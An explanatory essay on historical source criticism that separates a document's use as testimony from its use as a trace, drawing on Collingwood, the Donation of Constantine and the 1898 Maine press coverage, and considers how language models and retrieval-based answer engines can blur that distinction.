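# Teaching AI models to tell a source's testimony from its value as historical evidence

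## What does it mean to use a source as testimony, and what as a trace?

A historian may rely on an old newspaper's account to learn what happened, or read the same account as evidence of what people thought. The rules for keeping these two uses apart come from source criticism, the methods by which historians decide what a source can and cannot show. These rules now matter for artificial intelligence too, because chatbots and AI search tools compose answers from documents that people wrote for a purpose. Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep the two uses apart, though most of their tests measure only one part of the skill.

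### Four claims from one article

Take an invented case. In October 1919 the workers of a small mill town walk out. The town's newspaper, the *Courier*, whose owner holds shares in the mill, prints an unsigned article blaming the strike on foreign agitators from the city. A century later a reader could draw any of four claims from that article:

- Foreign agitators caused the strike.
- The writer believed that foreign agitators caused the strike.
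- The *Courier* told its readers that foreign agitators caused the strike.
- The town believed that foreign agitators caused the strike.

These claims are worded almost identically, so people move from one to the next without noticing, but the evidence they need differs a great deal. It helps to start with the claim about publication, which needs the least evidence beyond the article itself, and to ask what more each further claim requires.

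Once somebody has the page in hand, it is almost certain that the *Courier* printed the accusation. The copy could be fake or a scanner could have garbled the text, but Utrecht University's *Source Criticism*, a guide for history students, notes that most historians seldom face doubts about authenticity. The Danish historian Bent Egaa Kristensen, in *Tekst, virkelighed og metode* ("Text, reality and method"), gives the general reason that whatever a person says, and however she says it, it is certain that she said it.

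The writer's beliefs are a different matter, as Kristensen shows with an example from his own quarrel with a fellow historian, Dorthe Gert Simonsen. She had written that she saw little to gain from discussing his views in detail. He could take her at her word. He could also read her irritable vocabulary, such as "hair-splitting", as a sign of how she felt. Both readings assume that her words expressed her mind. The fact that she had nonetheless written eighteen pages against him does not depend on that assumption.

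The *Courier*'s writer may have believed the accusation, written what the owner wanted, or copied a wire story without much thought. A private letter in which he repeated the accusation to his sister would suggest that he believed it, because he had less reason to pretend to her. Without something like that, we can safely conclude only that somebody at the *Courier* either believed the accusation or was content for readers to believe it.

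Inferring what the town believed requires evidence about the town, such as who read the *Courier* and whether the strikers had a paper of their own. An editor may argue a point hardest when his readers doubt it. Even trained people make this kind of inference too quickly. Marino (2022), in *Rethinking Historical Thinking*, gave ten sources on the Battle of Passchendaele, a British offensive of 1917, to two specialists on the First World War, fourteen doctoral students who worked on other periods and subjects, and fourteen high-school students. He asked them why each source might mislead and how they would use it in a historical account. One source was an army dispatch that presented the battle as a success in wearing down the German army. A doctoral student wrote that it showed the kinds of narrative the public "would have been exposed to", which is a fair inference. Another wrote that it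 gave a sense of "the state of mind of the British public", which the dispatch alone cannot show.

That leaves the claim about the strike itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lays out the reasoning that would carry a cautious hearer from a report to a fact:

1. This person is telling me something.
2. This person, or people like this person, have generally been reliable about such things.
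3. So this person is probably reliable now.
4. So the thing is true.

(Philosophers disagree over whether a hearer needs to reason this way or may trust a speaker until something looks wrong.) For the *Courier*, the weak point is the premise about past reliability. The Utrecht guide tells students to ask whether the author had first-hand experience of the facts, whether he was competent to judge them, and what motives he had. The *Courier*'s writer could fail on each count if he got his story from the mill's manager, knew nothing of the men's grievances, and worked for a shareholder. Nor can anyone witness a cause directly. A reporter could see a stranger making a speech at the mill gate, but to know that the speech brought the men out, he would have to know what they would have done without it.

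The *Courier*'s accusation may still be true. But a paper with that owner would probably have printed much the same article whether or not agitators had come, so its publication is weak evidence that they did.

### Testimony, trace, tendency and attribution

**Use as testimony** means citing a source as evidence that what it says is true, as when someone cites the *Courier* article to establish that agitators caused the strike. **Use as a trace** means citing a source to show what someone said, believed or wanted others to believe, whether or not it was true. Someone might cite the same article this way to establish what the *Courier* told its readers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts every occasion on which one person tells another something as testimony, so the term isn't limited to courtrooms.

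Whether a source is used as testimony or as a trace depends on what the reader's conclusion rests on, and the same words can be used either way. The article *Testimonial knowledge* gives an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Audi. A woman sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice. A listener who comes to believe this purely from the sound of her voice has learned what the sentence states, but has not relied on her word, and could have learned the same thing if she had sung different words.

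A statement can be useful as a trace even when it is a lie. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood illustrated this with a detective story in *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946. John Doe is found at his desk, stabbed in the back, and the rector's daughter confesses to the police. The village constable sees that she lacks the strength and the knowledge of anatomy to have done it, and that a real murderer would be in less of a hurry to accuse herself. Her confession is worthless as testimony, but the constable asks why she is lying and decides that she must be shielding someone. He rules out her father because he is a rector, and correctly concludes that she suspects her young man, Richard Roe, a medical student. Collingwood observes that the constable started from a true statement of his own, "the rector's daughter tells me that she killed John Doe", rather than from her claim,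 "I killed John Doe".

The constable then makes the mistake that matters most for the *Courier*. After working out whom the girl suspects, he forgets that he set out to learn who did it. The murderer was the rector, so her suspicion was wrong, even though her confession was good evidence that she held it.

(Collingwood himself wanted more than this distinction requires. He held that a historian who accepts anyone's testimony simply as testimony has stopped doing history. One can keep the two uses apart and still think that historians may sometimes take a witness's word.)

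A source's **tendency** is the direction in which its author's interests or loyalties push the account. The *Courier*'s tendency is to favor the mill's owners, so its articles will probably make the strike look foreign and needless, and say little about wages. A partisan account can still be true. Its slant is also a reason to read it as a trace, because the slant is evidence of how the owners' side explained the strike.

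**Attribution** means saying in the text whose claim or opinion is being reported. The sentence "The *Courier*, whose owner held shares in the mill, blamed foreign agitators" is true even if foreign agitators didn't cause the strike, for the same reason that the constable's sentence was true. But a person who asks what caused the strike and gets only the *Courier*'s opinion, even correctly labelled, will most likely come away believing that agitators caused it.

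### Why "reliable or unreliable" is an incomplete verdict

Whether the *Courier* is reliable depends on what it is being used for. Even fairly elementary teaching materials make this point. *Evaluating Evidence*, a chapter in the University of Texas at Arlington's student guide to historical method, uses the example of a newspaper editorial from Atlanta during the American Civil War. Historians can use it to study the attitudes of people who supported the Confederacy, but they cannot accept as fact what it reports about Union troop movements. An entry in Western Australia's school curriculum, SCSA's *ACHHS189*, teaches pupils that a source's reliability and usefulness both depend on the questions they ask of it. Collingwood went further, writing that "nothing is evidence except in relation to some definite question".

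One of Marino's doctoral students judged a 1931 book by General Hubert Gough both as testimony and as a trace. Gough had led the first phase at Passchendaele and wanted to blame his commander for it. The student called the book inherently unreliable about the war, but "very reliable as a source about 'narratives' of the war".

The same study's results for high-school students are decent evidence that spotting a source's slant and knowing what to do with the source are separate abilities. Most students could explain why a source was suspect, for example because a memoir is one man's opinion or a London newspaper favours the British side. But when asked to propose a use for the source, most just summarised its contents, and they often took the dispatch and the newspaper at face value as descriptions of the battle. The study was small, and it is weak evidence of how often students notice bias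 unprompted, because Marino had picked sources with known faults and asked everyone to look for them.

The point applies to honest sources as well as partisan ones. Collingwood noted that a witness with a reputation for honesty and knowledge may on one occasion be misinformed or misunderstand what he saw. Marino's material included a 1986 interview with a veteran of Passchendaele, then in his mid-eighties. Nobody accused him of lying, but the participants pointed out that seventy years of later experience may have shaped his memories. They still wanted the interview for a private soldier's view of the battle. If the *Courier*'s owner were instead a fair-minded man with no shares, and a forged leaflet deceived his careful reporter, the article would have almost no tendency but would still be wrong about the strike. A reader who screened only for bias would accept it as fact. The article would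 also be a better trace than before of what the reporter believed, since he would have had no obvious reason to write anything else.

### Language models, prompts and retrieval

A **language model** is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing by repeatedly comparing its predictions with what the author wrote and slightly adjusting its internal numbers to improve them. Predicting well requires grammar and much of what people have written about the world, so the model learns both. But training rewards predictions that match the text, whether or not the text is true. If many newspapers of 1919 blamed strikes on foreigners, a model learns that such sentences are likely in newspapers of that period. It may also learn from later historians that those newspapers had motives for blaming foreigners.

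Developers then usually apply **fine-tuning**, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on ratings of the model's answers. Fine-tuning turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions, and it permanently changes the model's numbers. A **prompt**, which leaves those numbers unchanged, is the text the model receives when it is used: the user's question, any standing instructions from the developer, and any accompanying documents.

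**Retrieval-augmented generation**, or RAG, is a way of filling the prompt with documents fetched for the question. Most answer engines (search products or chatbots that reply with a written answer and cited pages) work roughly like this:

1. *Search.* The system looks for pages that match the user's question.
2. *Select passages.* It cuts the pages into pieces and keeps those that seem most relevant.
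3. *Write with citations.* The model receives the question and the selected pieces, and composes an answer with links to the pages.

Each step can lose information a historian would want to keep. A search for the cause of the mill strike will favour a page that explicitly names a cause, as the *Courier*'s article does. The selected passage may come without the newspaper's name and date. When the model writes the answer, it may shorten "the *Courier* blamed foreign agitators" to "foreign agitators caused the strike" and add a link to the *Courier*, which makes the sentence look well supported. Real answer engines have failed in related ways.

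A model can repeat a recorded belief as fact, telling a user who asks what caused the strike that agitators were behind it. It can also make the opposite mistake and reject a biased source when the question is about opinion. If a user asks how the local press explained the strike, the model might dismiss the *Courier* as unreliable and answer from a modern history of the mill.

Teachers see both errors in their pupils. This proves nothing about models, but it suggests how one error can lead to the other. *Bias Bugaboo*, an essay from Bringing History Home, a programme for teaching history in the early school grades, describes students who at first took everything they read at face value. Once they realised that evidence has human authors, they decided that nothing could be believed. In *cut bias*, from Tes, a British magazine for teachers, a history teacher reports that pupils call any source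 with a viewpoint biased, then unreliable, then not worth discussing.

Ruth Sandwell, who writes on history teaching, points to a likely common cause. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Sam Wineburg had students and historians think aloud as they read historical texts, and the students could usually ask only whether a text was true. A reader who asks only that about the *Courier* article will either report its accusation as fact or discard the article. Training a model to be more suspicious of partisan sources would lead it to discard articles it would otherwise have believed, and a test that counted only repeated falsehoods would score this as pure improvement.

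## How did historians come to separate the two uses?

Historians exposed forged documents long before they had a theory of how a forgery could be useful. The most famous example is the Donation of Constantine. Some of the evidence that discredited it as testimony about the fourth century later helped historians use it as a trace of the eighth century.

### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation is a Latin decree in the name of the Roman emperor Constantine, who ruled from 306 to 337. The speaker says Pope Sylvester I cured him of leprosy and baptised him. In thanks, he grants Sylvester and all later popes power over Rome, Italy and the western provinces, and says he will move his government to the east. Popes and church lawyers relied on the text for centuries. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote a treatise against it, and by about 1600 even the Catholic historian Cesare Baronio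 had conceded that it was a forgery.

Valla's arguments vary in quality. He began by arguing from human nature that no emperor gives away half his empire, and that Constantine's sons and the Senate would never have allowed it. He composed the speeches they would have made. This is weak evidence, because rulers sometimes do strange things, and one who believed that a pope had cured him of leprosy might make such a gift.

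Valla also asked what evidence the gift would have left behind. If popes had governed the West, somebody would have struck coins in their names and historians would have recorded the handover. He knew of no such coins, and ancient historians reported that Constantine's sons inherited the empire. This argument is much stronger, because a change of government over half the Roman world could hardly have gone unnoticed.

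His best-known argument was about words. The forger has Constantine consult his "satraps", a title for Persian governors that Romans of the time did not give to their own officials. The forger also lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, but later has Constantine announce that he will build a city there. A copyist might have introduced one such error into a genuine decree, but probably not all of them.

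The Donation is therefore unreliable as testimony about Constantine. Its author lived far too late to know anything first-hand about him and took the leprosy story from an older legend. The real Constantine was baptized only shortly before his death.

Valla more or less stopped there. He wanted to show that the popes had no title to rule, and his employer, King Alfonso of Aragon, was fighting for the kingdom of Naples against the pope's wishes. (So one of the most celebrated works of source criticism is also a partisan pamphlet. Its arguments survive because readers can check them without trusting Valla.)

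To use the Donation as a trace, a historian has to ask who would have written it, and when. The wrong words help here, because later scholars could compare the forger's phrasing with dated letters from the popes' own writing office, and they found the closest matches in the eighth century. At that time the popes could no longer count on the emperor in Constantinople, and were bargaining with the Frankish kings for land and for protection against the Lombards, who had conquered much of Italy. A decree in which an emperor freely left the West to the pope would have suited the popes well. Most historians therefore read it as evidence of how someone close to the papacy wanted to justify the pope's independence. The details are less certain. Some think the forger mainly wanted to glorify the pope's Lateran church, and the German medievalist Johannes Fried has argued that the forger worked in the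 Frankish kingdom in the ninth century.

To learn how later people received the Donation of Constantine, historians have to read what those people wrote about it as well as the forged text. The emperor Otto III dismissed it as a fabrication in 1001. Pope Leo IX quoted it at length in the 1050s in a dispute with the patriarch of Constantinople, so the papal court evidently thought it worth relying on. Dante, in the early fourteenth century, took it to be genuine but argued that Constantine had no right to give the empire away.

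### Sorting documents into classes

German historians of the nineteenth century tried to give such practices a theoretical basis, and they began by sorting their material. In *Principles of History* (German original 1868), Droysen divided it by how it had reached the present. Remains, such as roads, laws, customs and business letters, survive directly from the period. Sources are people's ideas of the period, handed on so that others would remember it, as in a chronicle. Monuments combine the two, as when an inscription both decorates a gate and commemorates a victory.

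The English word "Sources" can mislead here. E. Benjamin Andrews's 1893 translation of Droysen uses it for the German *Quellen*. In this scheme, Droysen reserved *Quellen* for accounts meant to preserve a memory, so a tradesman's bill would not count.

Droysen already saw that one document could belong to both categories. His list of remains includes "historical works as products of their time", so a chronicle is both an account of a war and a remnant of the society that produced it. He added that the value of each kind of material depends on the investigator's purpose.

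Ernst Bernheim simplified the scheme in his *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* ("Textbook of historical method", first published 1889). He used *Quellen* for all historical material and split it into remains (*Überreste*) and tradition (*Tradition*), which he defined as whatever has come down to us indirectly, through human *Auffassung*. The Polish philosopher Jerzy Giedymin translated that word as "mind" and asked what it could mean for something to reach us through a mind. Kuligowska (2009), in *Koncepcja źródła historycznego Ernsta Bernheima* ("Ernst Bernheim's concept of the historical source"), defends the scheme against critics who, she thinks, misread it. She replies to Giedymin that *Auffassung* means a way of grasping or understanding something. On her translation the definition makes sense, because a chronicler describes a battle as somebody understood it.

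Bernheim classed newspapers, pamphlets and letters as remains, along with kitchen waste, because their makers had not set out to inform posterity. This is true of the *Courier*, the invented mill-town newspaper whose writer blamed a strike on foreign agitators, since he was writing for the next day's readers. But unlike kitchen waste, his article contained a claim that could be false. The distinction between remains and tradition is therefore different from the distinction between trace and testimony, and anyone who trusts the *Courier* on the strike because newspapers are "remains" has confused the two.

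Sarti (2024), in *Source genres in history writing*, describes how this confusion persisted through Ahasver von Brandt's textbook, which was in print from 1958 into the present century and passed on to German students the idea that remains are the more trustworthy class. She points out that coins, a standard example of remains, also show rulers as they wanted to be seen.

Bernheim warned that the boundaries between his categories were fluid. A history book belongs to tradition when we read it to learn what happened, and to remains when we study it as literature of its day. A painting normally counts as remains, but it belongs to tradition when we use it to learn about the events it depicts. He cited the patriotic exaggeration in certain French paintings as a reason to notice the difference.

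He had also borrowed most of his definition of a source from the archivist Heinrich August Erhard, who published it in 1836. Kuligowska considers Erhard the bolder of the two, because he held that things from the past are only objects until a historian turns them into sources.

### Testing one statement at a time

Classifying a document doesn't tell a historian whether to believe it. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), who taught at the Sorbonne, offered a long series of tests of a document's reliability in *Introduction to the Study of History*, a manual first published in French in the late 1890s.

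Their first rule was to stop judging documents whole. They complained that historians divide authors into sheep and goats, doubt the goats, and then copy out whatever the sheep wrote. But even a deed of sale contains separate statements about the date, the place, the seller, the buyer, the object and the price, and any one of these could be wrong while the others are right. For each statement, Langlois and Seignobos wanted the historian to ask two things:

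- *Did the author have a reason to lie?* He might want some practical advantage, favour his own party, flatter himself, please his public or improve the story. He might also have had to fill in an official form that didn't fit the facts. They thought that nearly every report of a meeting contains some small fiction about the hour or who was present.
- *Could he have been mistaken?* He might have been prejudiced, badly placed to see, or too bored to look. Or the matter might be one that nobody can simply observe, such as the customs of a whole people.

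They then looked for reasons to trust a statement, for example that it harms the author's cause. Even this test can fail. Charles IX of France said he had organised the 1572 St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants. Langlois and Seignobos considered this a false boast that later readers had mistaken for a confession.

In their view, a single report of an outside event "is never enough to establish that fact", however thoroughly a critic tests it, and the best label the critic can give it is "very probably true". But they considered any idea that someone expressed "a definite, unimpeachable fact", and held that one document is enough to prove that the idea existed.

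This comes close to the distinction between testimony and trace, and they were careful about its limits. An author may copy a formula he does not understand, so somebody once had the idea, but perhaps not him. The moral views in a document give "at most the individual standards of the author", so a historian who wants to know the standards of the age has to compare several authors. The oldest surviving copy of the Donation, from the ninth century, therefore proves that somebody had by then imagined an emperor giving the West to a pope, but not that anyone else found the story believable.

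Langlois and Seignobos drew the distinction but did rather little with it. "We have no direct interest in the author," they wrote, since they saw him only as the medium through which historians reach outside facts. They left the study of ideas and beliefs to specialists in art, law, philosophy and folklore.

### Letting the question decide

Marc Bloch, a French historian of the Middle Ages, was very interested in the author of a source. He wrote *The Historian's Craft* in 1941 and 1942, and it was published in 1949, five years after the Gestapo shot him. Bloch contrasted people who deliberately inform later readers with "witnesses in spite of themselves", who reveal something while doing something else. The same person can be both. The Duke of Saint-Simon filled his memoirs with news of Louis XIV's reign, much of it wrong, and unintentionally showed how a great nobleman at that court saw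 the world.

Bloch applied this to forgeries too. A historian who proves that Charlemagne never issued a certain charter to the church at Aachen avoids a mistake. If he also proves that the emperor Frederick Barbarossa's circle forged it to serve their own imperial ambitions, he learns something about the twelfth century.

Unintended evidence can also mislead. Before historians can infer Saint-Simon's attitudes from his gossip, they have to know when the duke was reporting, joking or settling a score. So they first have to read his sentences as things he was trying to tell someone, and check at least some of them against the facts.

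The Danish historian Kristian Erslev (1852–1930) had gone further a generation earlier. In his early teaching he graded sources much as his contemporaries did, by whether they were first-hand and how good their information was. In *Historisk Teknik* ("Historical technique", 1911) he argued that because we have no direct access to the past, only to somebody's representation of it, a historian has to judge each source by its bearing on what he wants to know. His successors developed this into the **functional view of sources**, which holds that whether a source is testimony or trace depends on the historian's question, not on the source's nature. In Danish terms, the same chronicle is a *beretning* (an account) for one question and a *levning* (a remnant) for another.

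The idea spread slowly. Historians at Aarhus built on it from the 1950s, while the University of Copenhagen kept to the older approach into the 1970s. Its supporters also disagree about how much the historian's question decides. H. P. Clausen of Aarhus stressed that sources always need interpretation and that historians make their knowledge in the present. *Kildekritisk Tekstsamling* ("Source-critical reader"), an Aarhus textbook of 1978, held that a source's content is fixed and only its use depends on the question, and that what historians read may lead them to change the question. The Norwegian historian Knut Kjeldstadli adds that sources do not support every interpretation. The textbook's position seems right, because Valla chose to ask about the word "satraps", but the word was already in the text.

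### Can historians do without trusting witnesses?

The philosopher Collingwood thought historians still deferred far too much to witnesses. He criticized "scissors-and-paste" history, in which the historian picks a subject, looks for statements about it by people who ought to know, and joins the extracts into a narrative. He said ancient and medieval historians had no other method. From the seventeenth century onwards, historians learned to cross-examine their authorities, but he considered this just a better form of scissors and paste, because the critic still decided only whether to keep or discard each extract. He thought Langlois and Seignobos's manual was about as useful to a modern reader as a physics book that left out relativity.

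Collingwood thought a historian should ask of a statement, "What does this statement mean?" He meant both what the author intended and what the historian can learn about his subject from the fact that this person made the statement with that intention. Collingwood credited the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico with seeing, early in the eighteenth century, that a statement nobody can accept literally may still express something in the conventions of its time.

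This explains well why the Donation is still worth reading. But Collingwood also wrote that a scientific historian never asks whether a ready-made statement is true or false, and his own story contradicts this. The constable could ask why the rector's daughter was lying only because he had already decided that her confession was false. Likewise, historians had to find out that Constantine had not issued the Donation before they could ask why an eighth-century cleric forged it.

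The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised a different objection in *Testimony* (1992). He pointed out that historians can't go and look at the past, so they depend on witnesses for even the plainest facts, such as that there were three days of street fighting in Brussels in September 1830. He also argued that testimony can't be unreliable in general, because hearers have to connect speakers' words with how things are to understand what they mean. If reports had no regular connection with the facts, nobody could work out what the words meant.

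The argument about language is probably correct, but a historian needs more. It rules out the possibility that reports are generally worthless, but it doesn't establish whether this particular report from Brussels is true, since a liar relies on the same general expectation of truthfulness as an honest witness.

Coady makes a simpler and stronger objection to Collingwood, who insisted that the detective who solves the murder relies on nobody's word. Yet the detective knows that the garden gate was freshly painted after tea on the day of the murder. John Doe, who painted it, was the murder victim, so presumably somebody else told the detective.

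Part of the dispute is about what "testimony" means. Collingwood used the word only for a statement that a historian accepts on another person's authority, and said that once there are independent grounds for the statement, "the case is no longer one of testimony". By that definition, a historian who compares several accounts of the Brussels fighting and then believes them isn't relying on testimony, but he is still citing witnesses for the truth of what they said. Collingwood was right that the historian is responsible for deciding to believe them, but that doesn't mean he could do without them.

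The American philosopher Richard Moran describes the two attitudes. Suppose you see people outside in thick coats and conclude that it is cold. The coats are evidence, but they would be much worse evidence if you learned that the people had put them on to make you think it was cold. A friend who tells you that it is cold also means you to believe it, but this doesn't count against him, because he is openly vouching for what he says. Historians seldom have that relationship with a dead witness, who gave them no personal assurance. They also have to persuade colleagues, who will want reasons anyone can examine for trusting the witness.

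Historians of the Holocaust can depend heavily on witnesses. Hardly any German records survive from the slave-labour camps at Starachowice in Poland, so Christopher Browning reconstructed their history in *Remembering Survival* (2010) mainly from the accounts of 292 survivors. He needed accurate information from them on many points, and compared the accounts with one another to decide what was true. Browning also distinguishes an account's factual accuracy from its authenticity. Since the 1970s many historians have turned to survivors for authenticity, to learn what it was like to live through the events, and for this purpose a wrong date may matter very little.

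### Documents that serve one use better

The question decides what a source is, but not every document is useful for every question. Every document is a trace of something, if only of the fact that somebody made it, but far fewer can serve as testimony on a given point. Langlois and Seignobos ruled that a statement is "null and void" if its author could not have had any information about the matter. The forger of the Donation, for example, cannot be a witness to Constantine's reign, whatever question a historian asks.

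Some documents prove an event without reporting it. If Constantine had really issued the Donation, the decree would itself have been the gift, and historians would not have needed to trust his description of it. The same is true of a genuine treaty or contract. The warning about official forms still applies to the details of such documents. For example, a man's signature on minutes shows that he agreed to them, but he may not have been in the room at the time they give.

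Sarti accepts that no source has an absolute value, and objects to the old classes because they suggest otherwise. She wants historians to think about genres instead, such as letters, laws, newspapers or coins, and ask who made them, for whom, and how far they travelled. Her examples come from Britain under the later Stuarts. For a book on espionage under Charles II, Alan Marshall looked for papers marked "secret" or "confidential", because published pamphlets would not have answered his question. Samuel Pepys's diary is a fine eyewitness account of London in the 1660s, but it is a poor guide to what the city's lower classes thought, because he was a naval administrator.

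Sarti recommends pamphlets as a source for lower-class opinion, at least in London, because they were cheap. They are a reasonable place to look, but she also describes them as propaganda, which people printed to change opinion. The low price is evidence that poorer Londoners could buy them, but not that the buyers agreed with what they read.

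## When is a biased newspaper good evidence of public opinion?

Newspapers raise the same problem as cheap pamphlets for anyone who wants to know what their readers thought. In a famous American case, several New York papers blamed Spain for the loss of a battleship in 1898, and the United States went to war with Spain that April. People still cite those papers as proof of what Americans thought, or of what made them think it.

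### What the *Journal* printed

The battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 men. Cuba was then a Spanish colony, and Spain had been fighting a rebellion there since 1895. William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* was a leading "yellow" paper, as sensational dailies were then called. Two days after the explosion, the *Journal* ran the headline "Destruction of the War Ship Maine Was the Work of an Enemy".

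In further headlines, the paper announced that naval officers were "unanimous" that someone had destroyed the ship on purpose, and offered $50,000 for evidence to convict the criminals. A cross on a picture of the ship marked where a mine might have gone off. The paper added that "not a single fact to the contrary has been produced."

The text under the headline was more cautious. The *Journal*'s correspondent in Havana had cabled that many Spaniards there secretly thought a mine had sunk the ship. The article explained how Spaniards could have moored the *Maine* over a mine and fired it by wire, but hedged this with "it is believed" and "if this can be proven". The same day, Hearst's evening paper, the *New York Evening Journal*, dropped the hedges. Its headline, "War! Sure! Maine Destroyed by Spanish", went on to say that the discovery of a torpedo hole had "proved absolutely" who was to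 blame.

The claim that officers were unanimous was false on the day it appeared. That morning's *New York Times* quoted a naval captain who did not believe anyone had sunk the ship deliberately. He knew coal could catch fire in a ship's bunkers despite careful inspection, and described such a fire beside the ammunition on another American warship, the *New York*.

The *Journal* also reported that Theodore Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, was convinced the explosion was no accident. He may well have been, but it would be better to have this from his own letters. A month later he publicly doubted an interview that the *Journal* had printed with him, and Ihmsen, in *Letter from Max F. Ihmsen to Theodore Roosevelt*, protested that nobody had ever accused him of lying about an interview. (That quarrel may concern a different article.)

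### What sank the ship

A naval court of inquiry reported on 21 March 1898. According to RealClearHistory (2019), it concluded unanimously that a mine under the hull had destroyed the *Maine*, but said it could find no evidence "fixing the responsibility" on anyone. The official verdict therefore supported only part of the *Journal*'s headline. The court had also considered a coal fire. In its report, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, it noted that an engineer had inspected the full bunker near the forward magazines on the day of the explosion, that the fire alarms worked, and that coal had never ignited by itself on the ship.

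In 1911 army engineers built a dam around the wreck so that investigators could examine it in detail. A second board found bottom plates bent inward and again blamed a mine. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*, technical experts at the time disagreed with both verdicts and thought a coal fire more likely.

Admiral Hyman Rickover commissioned the 1976 investigation as an independent study, though people sometimes call it a third naval inquiry. The Navy's history division published it as Rickover's *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*. Two specialists in underwater explosions, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, studied the 1911 photographs for him. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, they found that the explosion came from inside the ship and that a coal fire most likely set it off.

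The argument continued in 1998, when the firm Advanced Marine Enterprises ran computer simulations for *National Geographic* and judged a mine more probable than earlier investigators had thought. W. Joseph Campbell, a historian of American journalism, quotes the firm's reasoning that a coal fire would have blown the bottom plates outward. The Navy's historians still lean towards Rickover. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay* calls his work the best modern study.

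We can judge the *Journal* as a witness without knowing what sank the *Maine*. The same front page announced that the paper was sending divers to look at the wreck. Hearst's staff made their accusation before those divers had reported, so the accusation can't have depended much on how the ship actually sank.

### How much can one front page show?

On the functional view of sources, the same page can be testimony for one question and a trace for another. The **likelihood ratio** gives a way to say how good it is for each. It is how much more probable a report is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

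$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{report if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{report if the hypothesis is false})}$$

You can use the ratio by expressing your starting opinion as odds, multiplying those odds by the ratio, and converting the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves your opinion unchanged.

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a reader who knows the *Journal* well thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody sank the *Maine* on purpose. She thinks the paper would print its accusation with probability 0.95 if somebody did, and 0.90 if the sinking was an accident. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.06. Her starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.06 gives 0.45, which is a probability of about 31%, so the accusation has taught her almost nothing about whether the sinking was deliberate.

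The same arithmetic gives very different results for other questions:

| Hypothesis | Chance of the report if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sank the *Maine* on purpose | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 30% | 31% |
| The editor was hostile to Spain | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 50% | 86% |
| Most of the paper's readers blamed Spain | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 50% | 73% |

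The reader in the first row already knows that the *Journal* was hostile to Spain, so she expects the accusation either way. Someone who has never heard of the paper can learn a lot about the editor from the page, as in the second row. He should also take the accusation about the ship somewhat more seriously than she does, because for all he knows the editor prints such things only with good grounds.

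Multiplying by 6 again for the *Evening Journal*'s headline would be a mistake. Hearst owned both papers, so once we know the morning paper's line, the evening paper's agreement adds little evidence.

The last row needs the most caution because it assumes that the paper reflects its readers' opinions. If Hearst would have printed the same page whatever his readers thought, the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and someone who started at 50% should stay at 50%.

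### Why the page is better evidence of a belief than of the event

There is a general reason why an accusation like this one is better evidence of what its writer believed than of what happened. Suppose that the way the ship sank could affect the article only by affecting what the writer believed about it. Call the event $E$, the writer's belief $B$ and the report $R$. Then

$$I(E;R) \le I(B;R)$$

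where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another, on average. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Everything the article can reveal about the ship had to pass through the writer's head first. He could lose or garble information there, but he could not add any about the ship.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the writer prints the accusation with probability 0.90 if he believes it and 0.15 if he doesn't, so the ratio for his belief is 6. But he is credulous, and comes to believe in sabotage 95% of the time when it happened and 90% of the time when it didn't. The accusation then appears with probability 0.863 after sabotage and 0.825 after an accident, so the ratio for the event is only about 1.05. If he never made a mistake about how ships sank, the ratio for the event would rise to 6, the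 highest that better judgement could make it.

The argument fails when an event can affect what a newspaper prints other than through its editor's beliefs, which can happen when editors print what they do not believe. An editor might privately think the explosion was an accident but print word for word a diver's telegram describing plates bent inward. The telegram depends on the state of the wreck, not on the editor's opinion, so his paper is fairly good evidence about the ship but poor evidence of what he thought.

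An editor might print the accusation just to sell papers, without believing it. If he knows nothing else about the wreck, the inequality still holds, but it isn't much use, because his article is weak evidence of his belief too. The article does suggest that he expected the story to sell.

We can't use the inequality to draw conclusions about readers' opinions either, because those opinions are not a step between the ship and the printed page. We need a separate reason to think that the paper matched them.

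### Did the yellow papers represent the country?

In a popular story about how Hearst supposedly created the war, the artist Frederic Remington, in Cuba for Hearst's *Journal*, cabled that there would be no war, and Hearst replied that he would furnish one. Campbell (2000) points out that the only original source is the journalist James Creelman, who told the story in his memoirs to show the power and foresight of yellow journalism. The dates also don't fit the story well, because Remington's only trip to Cuba before the *Maine* exploded was in January 1897, when the rebellion was nearly two years old and Spain had sent almost 200,000 soldiers to put it down. The anecdote is poor testimony about Hearst, but a decent trace of how Creelman wanted people to see his profession.

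In *Remembering the Maine*, Campbell (2010) argues that the yellow papers did not even set the tone for other newspapers. He cites three kinds of evidence of very different strength. The *Fourth Estate*, a trade journal, wrote in 1898 that some papers had clamoured for war but the great majority had repeated the *Maine* captain's request to suspend judgement. The *New York Times* wrote in late February that there had been "no raving here" outside "the reckless newspapers". Later scholars who studied the press of the American heartland found few local papers that immediately and vigorously called for war.

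The trade journal had an obvious interest in making its industry look responsible. The *Times* competed with Hearst, and its praise of American calm was part of a boast that no "Latin race" would have behaved so well. The studies of local papers are much better evidence, because scholars who read what the papers printed don't need to rely on anyone's opinion of the press.

But those studies still describe newspapers rather than their readers. Subscribers may have been angry even where a small-town paper's editorials were calm, or bored by the furious ones in New York. Campbell has good grounds for denying that the *Journal* represented the American press, but somewhat weaker grounds for saying that the public was calm.

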